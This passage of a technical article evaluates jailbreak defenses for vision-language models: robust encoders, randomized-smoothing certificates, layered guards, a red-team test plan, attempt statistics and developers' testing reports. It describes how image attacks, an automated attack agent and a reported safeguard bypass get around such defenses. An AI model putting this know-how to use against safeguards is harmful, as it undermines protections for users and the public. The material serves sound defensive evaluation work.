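The circuit breaker column covers only the multimodal version. RTV is the one text-only defense in the table.

| Check | Circuit breakers | RTV | HiddenDetect | JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker knew the defense | Had the weights, but used a standard objective | Yes | Only on text models, where detection collapsed | Yes, on one model |
| Strong attacks, run until they stopped improving | One attack, no sign that it had finished | No, most of the step limit used | Not on VLMs | No, the patch had no visible effect |
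| Gradient masking | No test | No test | No test | Smooth threshold, but no further test |
| Threat model | White-box, 32/255 | White-box, added text only | Fixed content-based attacks | White-box, patch on a quarter of the image |
| Cost to harmless use | Almost none on general tests | About 5% false alarms, by design | 11.5% to 23.4% false alarms on sensitive-looking requests | MM-Vet: 32.1 to 31.6 on LLaVA |
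| Judge | People | A safety benchmark's judge | Dataset labels | Majority of a keyword rule and two guard models |

HiddenDetect labels each input by its source, not by whether the model would have answered it. So the detector gets credit for flagging requests that the model would have refused anyway, and its AUROC doesn't measure how many successful jailbreaks it would prevent.

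## Do adversarial training and certificates protect vision-language models?

Adversarial training and certificates protect vision-language models against small pixel changes, but there is much less evidence that they stop jailbreaks. They are the two approaches that held up when researchers re-tested defenses for image classifiers. But both depend on a limit on how far the attacker may change the image, and an attacker attempting a jailbreak doesn't have to stay within it.

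### Results on image classifiers

On the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026, the network in 33rd place had 88.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but only 60.0% under attack at 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues and 59.5% for a network from 2019. Some entries also needed a lot of training data beyond CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs. The one in 32nd place used 10 million synthetic images.

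In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that one of OpenAI's undefended CLIP models labels 94.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but none under attack at 4/255. Robust networks lose several points of ordinary accuracy but are far more accurate under attack. They also take longer to train, because each PGD step during training needs another forward and backward pass through the network. According to the paper, adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more compute.

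### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is the certificate method that works best on large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most common label wins a share $p_A$ of the copies, no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the result. Here $R$ is a Euclidean distance, which combines the changes to all the pixel values, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a share of 90%, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. With a share of 99%, it is 1.16.

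The proof works because shifting the image slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. After a change $\delta$, the label's share is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The image with a 99% share still has a share of at least 91% after a change of size 0.5, and at least 50% after a change of size 1.16.

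Nobody can measure $p_A$ exactly, so the method uses a cautious estimate, and proving a large radius takes many noisy copies. Suppose every copy gets the same label, and the tester accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. With $\sigma = 0.5$, 100 copies prove a radius of only 0.75, 1,000 prove 1.23, and 10,000 prove 1.60.

These radii cover smaller changes to each value as images get larger. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of about 1.7. The same change moves a 224-by-224-pixel image about 12.2, so a radius of 1.60 at that size only covers changing every value by about 1/255. More noise can give a larger radius, but the model must then recognize noisier pictures.

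### Robust image encoders

Most adversarial training for VLMs changes only the image encoder. FARE, a common baseline, trains a copy $F_\theta$ of CLIP's encoder to give an attacked image the same representation that the original encoder gives the clean image:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|F_\theta(x+\delta) - F_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The new encoder's representations stay close to those the language model was trained on, so a developer can put the encoder into a finished VLM without retraining the rest. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a second goal, which is to pull the attacked image's representation toward a caption of the picture and away from the most similar wrong caption. They report better robustness than earlier encoders of this kind, including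 at a budget of 2/255.

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) argue that staying close to the original CLIP limits how robust an encoder can become. Instead of FARE, which trains for only two passes over its data, they used encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained on huge collections of web images, and trained LLaVA to use them. Under a strong attack at 4/255 on one set of photographs, this raised the CIDEr score from 35.1 with FARE to 76.6. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches ones that people wrote, and it can exceed 100.

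Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a version of CLIP on adversarial images from the beginning. Training used about 5.8 billion samples and took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs. To save compute, they started with small images and two PGD steps, then moved to larger images and more steps. On ImageNet photographs attacked at 4/255, their encoder was 60.0% accurate, compared with 35.4% for FARE and zero for the original CLIP.

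Under attacks of size 8/255, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about photographs was 41.1% with the new encoder, compared with 20.7% with FARE. With no attack, its accuracy with the new encoder was 74.8%, slightly above the 71.5% with its ordinary encoder. But the new encoder is larger than the other two and takes larger images as input, so the training method may not explain the whole gain.

### A stronger attack widens the gap

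In the 2026 study that also tested random noise, Malik and colleagues compared several encoders inside LLaVA-1.5-7B under two attacks with a budget of 8/255. The first was a single run of Auto-PGD that pushed the model away from one correct caption or answer, and the second was the staged ensemble that had reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero. The table shows average caption scores on two datasets and average accuracy on four sets of questions.

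| Encoder | Captions: no attack | One attack | Staged ensemble | Answers: no attack | One attack | Staged ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G, trained on web data, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
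| AdvXLCLIP-L, trained on web data only | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |

FARE seemed to preserve almost half of the model's captioning ability under the single attack, but it preserved only 15% under the staged ensemble. AdvXLCLIP-L also scored lower under the ensemble, but its score was 3.2 times FARE's, up from 1.6 times under the single attack. A developer who had run only the weaker attack would have badly underestimated the difference between the two encoders.

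The 13.0 may somewhat understate FARE's performance, because Malik and colleagues retrained it at a higher resolution. Wang, Xie and colleagues also used a staged attack at 8/255, and their figures for FARE on the same two caption datasets average 23.4. They sampled different photographs, so the two averages aren't directly comparable, but both are far below 39.0.

Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on images paired with text matters more than scale alone. AdvXLCLIP-L's results partly support this, since it outperformed AdvXL-G, a larger encoder with additional training on ImageNet labels. The poor result for ViT-B/16 is weaker evidence, because that network is smaller and was trained on much less data.

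Robust encoders do worse on some unattacked images, and the averages partly hide this. On questions that require reading text in a picture, AdvXL-G had 22.6% accuracy with no attack, compared with 42.9% for ordinary CLIP and 39.0% for AdvXLCLIP-L. Fog was a bigger problem. As simulated fog increased from the lightest to the heaviest setting, caption scores fell by 14% with ordinary CLIP, 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84% with FARE. If an operator's cameras often face fog, such an encoder might do more harm than attackers would.

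### Adversarial training for the whole model

Developers can also train the rest of the VLM on attacked images. For an image $x$, a request $p$ and a correct reply $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x+\delta,\, p\big)\right]$$

This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues with a whole sentence in place of a label.

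Adversarial training fails if the VLM starts with an ordinary encoder. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the average caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 with no attack and to zero under the staged ensemble attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues independently tried the same thing and got a model that didn't work at all.

Starting from a robust encoder works better. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the extra training raised accuracy on questions under the staged ensemble from 25.9% to 30.2% and the caption score from 41.6 to 43.5. With no attack, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4% and the caption score from 96.1 to 92.1. The gains came from training the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder. When Malik and colleagues also trained the encoder, the caption score under attack fell to 35.1. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained their encoder too, but at a twentieth of the usual learning rate,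 and accuracy on questions at 8/255 rose from 41.1% to 52.4%. The lower rate may have preserved more of the encoder's robustness, but the two projects differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Jailbreaks with full access to the model

All these scores measure whether the model still describes a picture correctly. Malik and colleagues also ran Qi and colleagues' image attack with full access to each model, pairing the images with about 1,200 prompts meant to draw out toxic text. The table counts the replies that a toxicity classifier flagged.

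| Encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP, a method similar to FARE | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with the whole model trained | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At an attack budget of 16/255, every robust encoder cut toxic replies by at least half, although none of the training involved jailbreaks. At 128/255, which a user trying to jailbreak the model is free to use, FARE did worse than no defense. The two AdvXLCLIP-L models did much better, even though they were trained with a budget of only about 4/255.

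However, the attack was probably weaker than it could have been. Ordinary CLIP produced fewer toxic replies at 64/255 than at 16/255, which is a sign that the attack's search got stuck. The results for the AdvXLCLIP-L models barely changed between 64/255 and 128/255, which may be another sign. Malik and colleagues used their stronger staged ensemble attack for captions and answers but not for jailbreaks. FARE collapsed under that attack, which is a reason to expect that it would also produce more toxic replies in the jailbreak test.

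The table also has no row for the same prompts with an ordinary picture. In a similar test by Zong and colleagues, a toxicity classifier flagged 39% of the replies from undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B with no attack. The best robust models had rates of 16% to 22% under attack. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a general change in how the retrained models reply rather than from resistance to the attack. *Robust-LLaVA* reports an improvement of more than 10% against jailbreaks, but it shares its lead author with the 2026 study and tests related encoders, so it is not independent confirmation.

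Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to force models to write one of six exact messages, such as an insult or a link to a website. They ran 5,000 steps of Auto-PGD on ten photographs for each message. At 4/255, the attack always worked against ordinary CLIP and never against a robust encoder. At 16/255, it worked 65% of the time against FARE and 3.3% of the time against their most robust model. Forcing one exact sentence is harder than getting any harmful reply, so these rates are weak evidence about jailbreaks in general.

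### Certificates for written replies

Randomized smoothing needs a short list of labels, but a VLM can word the same refusal in many ways. If each wording counted as a separate label, no label would get a majority. According to Jain and colleagues, certificates have so far suited the image encoder best, and certifying a complete VLM remains difficult.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, get around this by classifying the replies:

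1. Keep the written request fixed and make many noisy copies of the image.
2. Have the VLM write a reply to each copy.
3. Have another language model label each reply as harmful or harmless.
4. If most replies are harmless, use the cautious estimate of their share to calculate a radius.

The same approach works for a robot that chooses from a fixed list of actions and for answers that a language model can group by meaning.

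They tested it on LLaVA 1.6, using the harmful requests from Qi and colleagues, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and Gemma 2 as the judge. The average certified radius was similar to those for image classifiers with 10,000 samples, and about half that with 100. On four A100 GPUs, certifying one input took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and 38 seconds with 1,000. For one of the four requests they plotted, the method gave no certificate because most of the replies to noisy copies were harmful.

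The guarantee allows for mistakes by the judge, but only of a convenient kind. If the judge wrongly flips a share $e$ of the verdicts, equally often in each direction, and calls at least a share $q$ of the replies harmless, then the true harmless share is at least

$$p = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}$$

When $q$ is above one half and $e$ is below it, $p$ is at least $q$, so an operator can safely use $q$ without knowing the error rate. Real judges' mistakes are more systematic. Suppose 30% of the replies are harmful but politely worded, and the judge passes them all. Its error rate is 30%, well under the one-half limit, yet it labels every reply harmless. The certified radius would then be too large.

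A majority is also a weak standard for jailbreaks, because almost half of the replies to noisy copies of an image could be harmful at the edge of the certified radius. As Seferis and colleagues acknowledge, the smoothed system returns only a verdict on the replies, not a reply. If the operator then sends the user the VLM's reply to the original image, the certificate doesn't cover that reply.

### Certificates for changes to image and text

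An attacker can usually change the text as well as the image. An image certificate holds only for the exact text used in the test, and a text certificate holds only for the exact image, so having both certificates gives no guarantee against an attacker who changes the image and text together.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, provide a joint certificate for a guard model called LLaVA-Guard. The aim is to prove that an attacker can't turn an "unsafe" verdict into a "safe" one by altering the image and adding a few tokens to the end of the text. Their method adds noise to the image and randomly replaces some of the tokens at the end. For each noisy text $z_1$ and noisy image $z_2$, it then compares how likely that pair is with the attack and without it:

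$$\gamma(z_1, z_2) = \frac{p(z_1 \mid \text{attacked text})}{p(z_1 \mid \text{original text})} \cdot \frac{p(z_2 \mid \text{attacked image})}{p(z_2 \mid \text{original image})}$$

In the worst case, the guard model flags exactly the pairs that the attack makes rarest. The method therefore takes pairs in increasing order of $\gamma$ until they account for the share that the guard actually flagged, then calculates their share after the attack. If that share stays above a threshold $\tau$, the attack cannot change the verdict.

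Delattre and colleagues built 400 test pairs from a collection of hateful memes. LLaVA-Guard classified the image and text in each pair as safe separately but unsafe together. With 10,000 samples, the average certified image radius was 3.76 against an attacker who could also add one token. The average certified text budget was 3.07 added tokens. These averages cover only the 100 pairs for which at least one of the compared methods could prove anything useful. When the attacker could change any token, the average budget fell to 0.33 tokens. Each input took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics processor.

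The image radius looks large mainly because the threshold is tiny. The smoothed guard calls a pair unsafe if it flags more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies, or about one in 22,000. For changes to the image alone, the radius is

$$R = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a pair that the guard flags in 53% of the copies gets a radius of 3.99, compared with 0.08 under an ordinary majority vote. Such a low threshold also makes false alarms likely, because a harmless pair counts as unsafe if the guard flags even one in 22,000 copies. And 10,000 samples aren't enough to detect flags that rare reliably, since at that rate they would contain no flags about 63% of the time.

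Delattre and colleagues also attacked the smoothed guard directly, using 20 examples. Within the certified limits, the attack apparently made about 74% of the noisy copies look safe. Changing the verdict required 99.995%, so the certificate held, but a majority vote would have failed.

### What a pixel limit leaves out

Neither adversarial training nor certification addresses images that contain a visible harmful request. Adding black letters that cover 2% of a white 224-by-224-pixel image changes it by an $\ell_2$ distance of about 55, while the largest radius that can be certified with 10,000 samples at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 1.60. Certifying a radius of 55 would require so much noise that the picture would be unrecognizable.

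A certificate also guarantees only that small changes to the input won't change the system's existing answer, even if that answer is harmful. If a VLM obeys an instruction typed in an image, smoothing can certify at most that it would also obey slightly altered copies. The same limit applies when a photograph makes an innocent-sounding request dangerous. The joint certificate covers such combinations of image and text, but only those the guard model already recognizes as unsafe.

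Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore changes that don't affect what a picture shows, so it doesn't teach the model to ignore a typed instruction, which is part of what the picture shows. The most useful robust encoders can still read text. When Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked their robust models at 16/255, parts of the target message began to appear as visible writing in the altered images. They suggest training on images that contain misleading text but leave this for future work.

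### The six checks

The table covers the most robust model from Malik and colleagues, the most robust model from Wang, Xie and colleagues, and the two certificates for VLM systems.

| Check | AdvXLCLIP-L, whole model trained | *Double Visual Defense* | Certificate for replies | Joint certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker knew the defense | Yes | Yes | The proof covers any attacker within the radius | The proof covers any attacker within both limits |
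| Strong attacks, run until they stopped improving | Strong for captions and answers, weak for jailbreaks | Strong for captions and answers | Not needed for the proof | Not needed for the proof, but one small test |
| Gradient masking | Other attack losses gave similar results | No specific test | Irrelevant to the proof | Irrelevant to the proof |
| Threat model | White-box, 8/255; jailbreaks up to 128/255 | White-box, up to 16/255 | Small image changes, fixed text | Small image changes and a few added tokens |
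| Cost to harmless use | Captions: 100.3 to 92.1; answers: 54.6% to 49.4% | Captions on one dataset: 121.7 to 108.6 | 38 seconds per input with 1,000 samples | About 500 seconds per input; lower accuracy |
| Judge | Reference captions and answers; toxicity classifier for jailbreaks | Reference captions and answers; people for forced messages | Gemma 2 | LLaVA-Guard's own verdict |

The joint certificate comes closest to failing the last check. It proves that LLaVA-Guard will keep classifying a pair as unsafe, but it doesn't show how many unsafe pairs LLaVA-Guard misses in the first place.

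## How should a multimodal jailbreak defense be tested?

A good test starts with a claim that the results could refute. Imagine a company that sells access to a VLM and keeps the weights secret. A purifier like DiffPure cleans each incoming image. The VLM writes an answer, and a guard model reads the request and the answer and blocks anything that looks harmful. For this defense, the six checks lead to the following plan:

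1. State the claim. For example, a user who knows the design but not the weights, and who may send any images and text up to 1,000 times per request, gets harmful answers to fewer than 5% of harmful requests.
2. Attack the VLM with no defense. An attack that fails here can't test the defense.
3. Attack the system with only the purifier switched on, then with only the guard, rebuilding the attacks each time.
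4. Attack the whole system.
5. In every round, use pictures of typed requests and harmful scenes as well as altered photographs.
6. Spend the full budget, and report how the success rate grows along the way.
7. Have people read every apparent success and a random sample of the failures.
8. Send harmless requests through the same system, including some that look risky.

### How much access should the testers have?

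The company would be partly right to object that a white-box test is too severe because its customers can't compute gradients and image jailbreaks rarely transfer between models. A white-box success wouldn't refute the company's claim, because it falls outside the stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues agree that a filter meant to stop outsiders needs a different test from a self-driving car's vision system.

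Even if attackers don't have the model's weights, the company should use them to run white-box attacks, because a defense that survives strong ones should also survive attackers who know less. If the defense fails, the testers can check whether someone without the weights could exploit the same weakness, perhaps with a public image encoder, as Zhang and colleagues did against six commercial models.

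At least one large developer already gives its testers more access than an attacker would have. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on its September 2026 flagship model, describes internal testers who could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' policies, neither of which users can see. OpenAI gave the testers this access because it makes jailbreaks easier to find and fix.

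### Attacking the parts and the whole

The table shows invented results for the imagined defense. Testers tried 100 harmful requests and rebuilt their attacks for each row. Each figure is the number of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Parts switched on | Altered photographs | Typed requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 |
| Purifier only | 30 | 59 |
| Guard only | 12 | 9 |
| Both | 11 | 9 |

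The purifier seems useful alone because it cuts the number of successful attacks with altered photographs from 80 to 30. If the purifier and the guard failed independently, only 4 or 5 altered photographs would get past both. In the table, 11 do, because the attacker searches for images that survive purification and also lead to answers the guard misses. The purifier adds almost no protection beyond the guard's, and it may make small print unreadable.

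Adding filters doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks on text models still worked when several guardrails ran together. To try to keep its layers from failing on the same inputs, OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers that screen its conversations.

Testing only the whole system can also hide a broken part. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example from November 2026, when the independent biosecurity group tested OpenAI's next flagship model with different safeguards switched on. Every version with full safeguards refused the requests in one biology test, but an early version without the biology classifiers rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. Testing only the finished product would have missed the fault and left users depending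 entirely on the classifiers.

A guard may have several parts. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier flags conversations on sensitive topics, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block them. The slower model doesn't check conversations that the classifier misses, so testers need to measure those misses separately.

Attacks with meaningful images have become easier to automate. In *ARMS*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that combines 17 attack methods, most of which rely on what the picture shows. The agent sends an image and text to a VLM, gets a harmfulness score from a judge and revises the attack. In three evaluations, it succeeded more than 90% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025. That model is old now, and the judge was another AI model. The agent also wasn't designed to beat any particular defense. The imagined company could make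 the agent a better test by telling it how the defense works and which part blocked each attempt.

### Rare successes and repeated attempts

Suppose the testers make 100 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a true chance $p$ of success, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which

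$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower that limit to 0.1%.

An attacker can also keep trying. The chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At 3% per attempt, a rate the clean test did not rule out, that chance is 95%. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 10% chance of success, the company would need about 2,840 trials with no successful attack.

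Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, which often isn't true:

- Trials can repeat each other. If a test uses ten requests with ten similar images each, and the images for a request always succeed or fail together, it has only ten independent trials. Zero successes would then allow a true rate of 26%.
- Some requests may be much easier to jailbreak than others. If an attack always works on one request in 100 and never on the rest, its average success rate is 1%. But an attacker who wants one particular answer gains nothing by repeating the attack.
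- Attackers learn. If each failure helps them improve the next attempt, 63% is too low.
- Operators ban accounts, which can make 63% too high.

An attacker's chance of success depends on how many attempts they get. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran 1,810 selected prompt-injection attacks on GPT-6 Astra. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally hard, 8.5% would mean about 0.6% per attempt, or 45% over 100 attempts. The figure for 100 attempts would be lower if some scenarios are harder than others, unless the attacker learns along the way. The published report gives results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts, which is more informative than a single average.

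No number of trials makes up for a weak attack, so the test budget should cover computation and human effort as well as queries. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. They add that a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day isn't secure the way cryptography is. A company that claims only to make attacks harder should publish how much computation and human effort, and how many queries, it takes to break its defense.

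### Reading the answers and counting refusals

The imagined defense needs people to read its answers because its guard is a model, and an automated judge may make the same mistakes. Checking the attacks that the judge marked as successful removes false positives but can't reveal harmful answers that both models missed. If people read the answers to 100 randomly chosen attacks that the judge marked as failed and find nothing harmful, up to about 3% of all the answers to such attacks could still be harmful.

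Over-refusal depends on the threshold at which the guard blocks an answer. Carlini and colleagues recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for defenses that reject inputs. For the guard, the curve would plot the share of harmful answers blocked against the share of harmless answers blocked at every threshold. Reporting only one threshold can hide a poor trade-off between the two.

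Small error rates can affect many people. Suppose 100 of a million requests are attacks and the guard wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It will block about 10,000 harmless requests to stop at most 100 attacks. This tradeoff may be acceptable if the attacks could help someone make a weapon, but probably not if they only produce insults.

Over-refusal needs to be tested separately in each sensitive subject, because general tests can miss it. In a biology test by SecureBio, whose results OpenAI published, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was meant to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also allowed fewer harmless requests (95.3% compared with 99%). OpenAI's own biology test showed a smaller change in the same direction, while its general tests showed Astra refusing fewer harmless requests than earlier models.

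Developers also adjust these thresholds after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update cut by about 85% the number of times Claude Fable 5 handed biology questions over to a less capable model. Such a change helps users, but the company then needs to repeat its test attacks, since a looser threshold may let more of them through.

### How developers test now

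OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of forbidden requests that combine text and images. The set dates from the 2025 launch of ChatGPT Agent, and the score is the share of safe responses. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI judged a small decline on hateful content statistically insignificant. Because the attacks don't change, the set is useful mainly for catching regressions.

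OpenAI's other jailbreak tests of Astra are much stronger, but it doesn't report separate results for images. One test uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. On high-risk biology prompts, Astra refused 97.3% and Sol 5.8%. The comparison favors Astra because the prompts were written to beat earlier OpenAI models. But half of them came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, which makes its high scores more convincing.

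Another test uses attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts, and OpenAI plots the pass rate against $n$. Astra again improved on earlier models. These tests leave out the production classifiers, so they measure the model alone.

OpenAI also attacked the model and its safeguards together. Part of its automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class graphics processors to run the model under attack, not counting the models attacking it. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with software exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures.

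Four private testing companies then combined human and automated attacks, and could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, though they may have found less serious ones. The criteria are based on how much forbidden behavior a jailbreak allows and how well the model still performs.

Anthropic similarly reports that its own staff, private organizations, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5. As of that report, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic also invites outside researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

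In the same post, Anthropic proposes a severity scale from 0 to 4 for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The scale is a sensible way to set priorities but a poor measure of whether a defense works, because even a complete bypass scores zero if it adds nothing to existing tools, for example when other public models would give the same help. A test report should give the success rate and the severity separately.

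Much of what the public knows about government testing comes from developers. OpenAI says that the UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and that the work is continuing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the company's cybersecurity safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". OpenAI's leaders used a more detailed internal Safeguards Report to decide that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company keeps that report private, partly because the details could help attackers, so outsiders can't check all the evidence behind the decision.

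### Are layered and secret safeguards enough?

Developers argue that no single safeguard has to be perfect. Anthropic combines refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of misuse, and expects them together to make successful jailbreaks rare and difficult. OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer because it expects someone making a biological weapon to need repeated help with many steps. Each request gives the company another chance to refuse or block it, or to ban the user.

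A simple calculation supports this argument. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the operator bans the account after 5% of failed attempts. The chance of getting a harmful answer before a ban is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%$$

An attacker who needs three harmful answers from the same account has only about a 0.5% chance of getting them all before being banned. Without bans, a patient attacker would eventually succeed.

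But an attacker with ten accounts has an 84% chance of getting at least one answer. A reusable jailbreak is worse because, once it works, the attacker may easily get the remaining answers. OpenAI includes both reusable jailbreaks and work split across accounts in its threat model for cyberattacks.

Rando and colleagues accept that layered and secret safeguards have clearly protected users. They object that complexity and secrecy prevent rigorous, repeatable tests by attackers who know the defense. For example, the calculation above depends on the 5% ban rate, which outsiders can't easily measure. Rando and colleagues also cite cases in computer security where keeping researchers from examining a system led to serious breaches.

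Under the rule for secrets from Carlini and colleagues, the random draw behind the purifier's noise is a legitimate secret, but the purifier's existence and the guard's general design are not. Keeping the design private may slow attackers down, but a claim of robustness shouldn't depend on it.

Giving private testers extra access answers part of the objection, because the testers can adapt their attacks to the safeguards. But the developer still chooses the testers, sets the criteria for success and decides what to publish.

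Events in June 2026 partly supported both sides. The US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and imposed export controls on the model three days after its release. Anthropic suspended the model for all users. It later reported that weaker public models could find the same software flaws, and that the method had exposed no unusual abilities. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

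Outside researchers brought this bypass to light after thousands of hours of organized testing. Defenders of layered safeguards see it as a minor bypass that the company fixed in under three weeks. But the 99% figure applies to the method Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop someone who adapted that method to evade it.

Developers could publish more without showing attackers how to break their defenses. The company behind the imagined defense could release its threat model, the budget, the number of trials and successes with each part switched on and off, and the refusal rate on harmless requests, while keeping the successful images and prompts private. It could also let outside testers publish their results without its approval.
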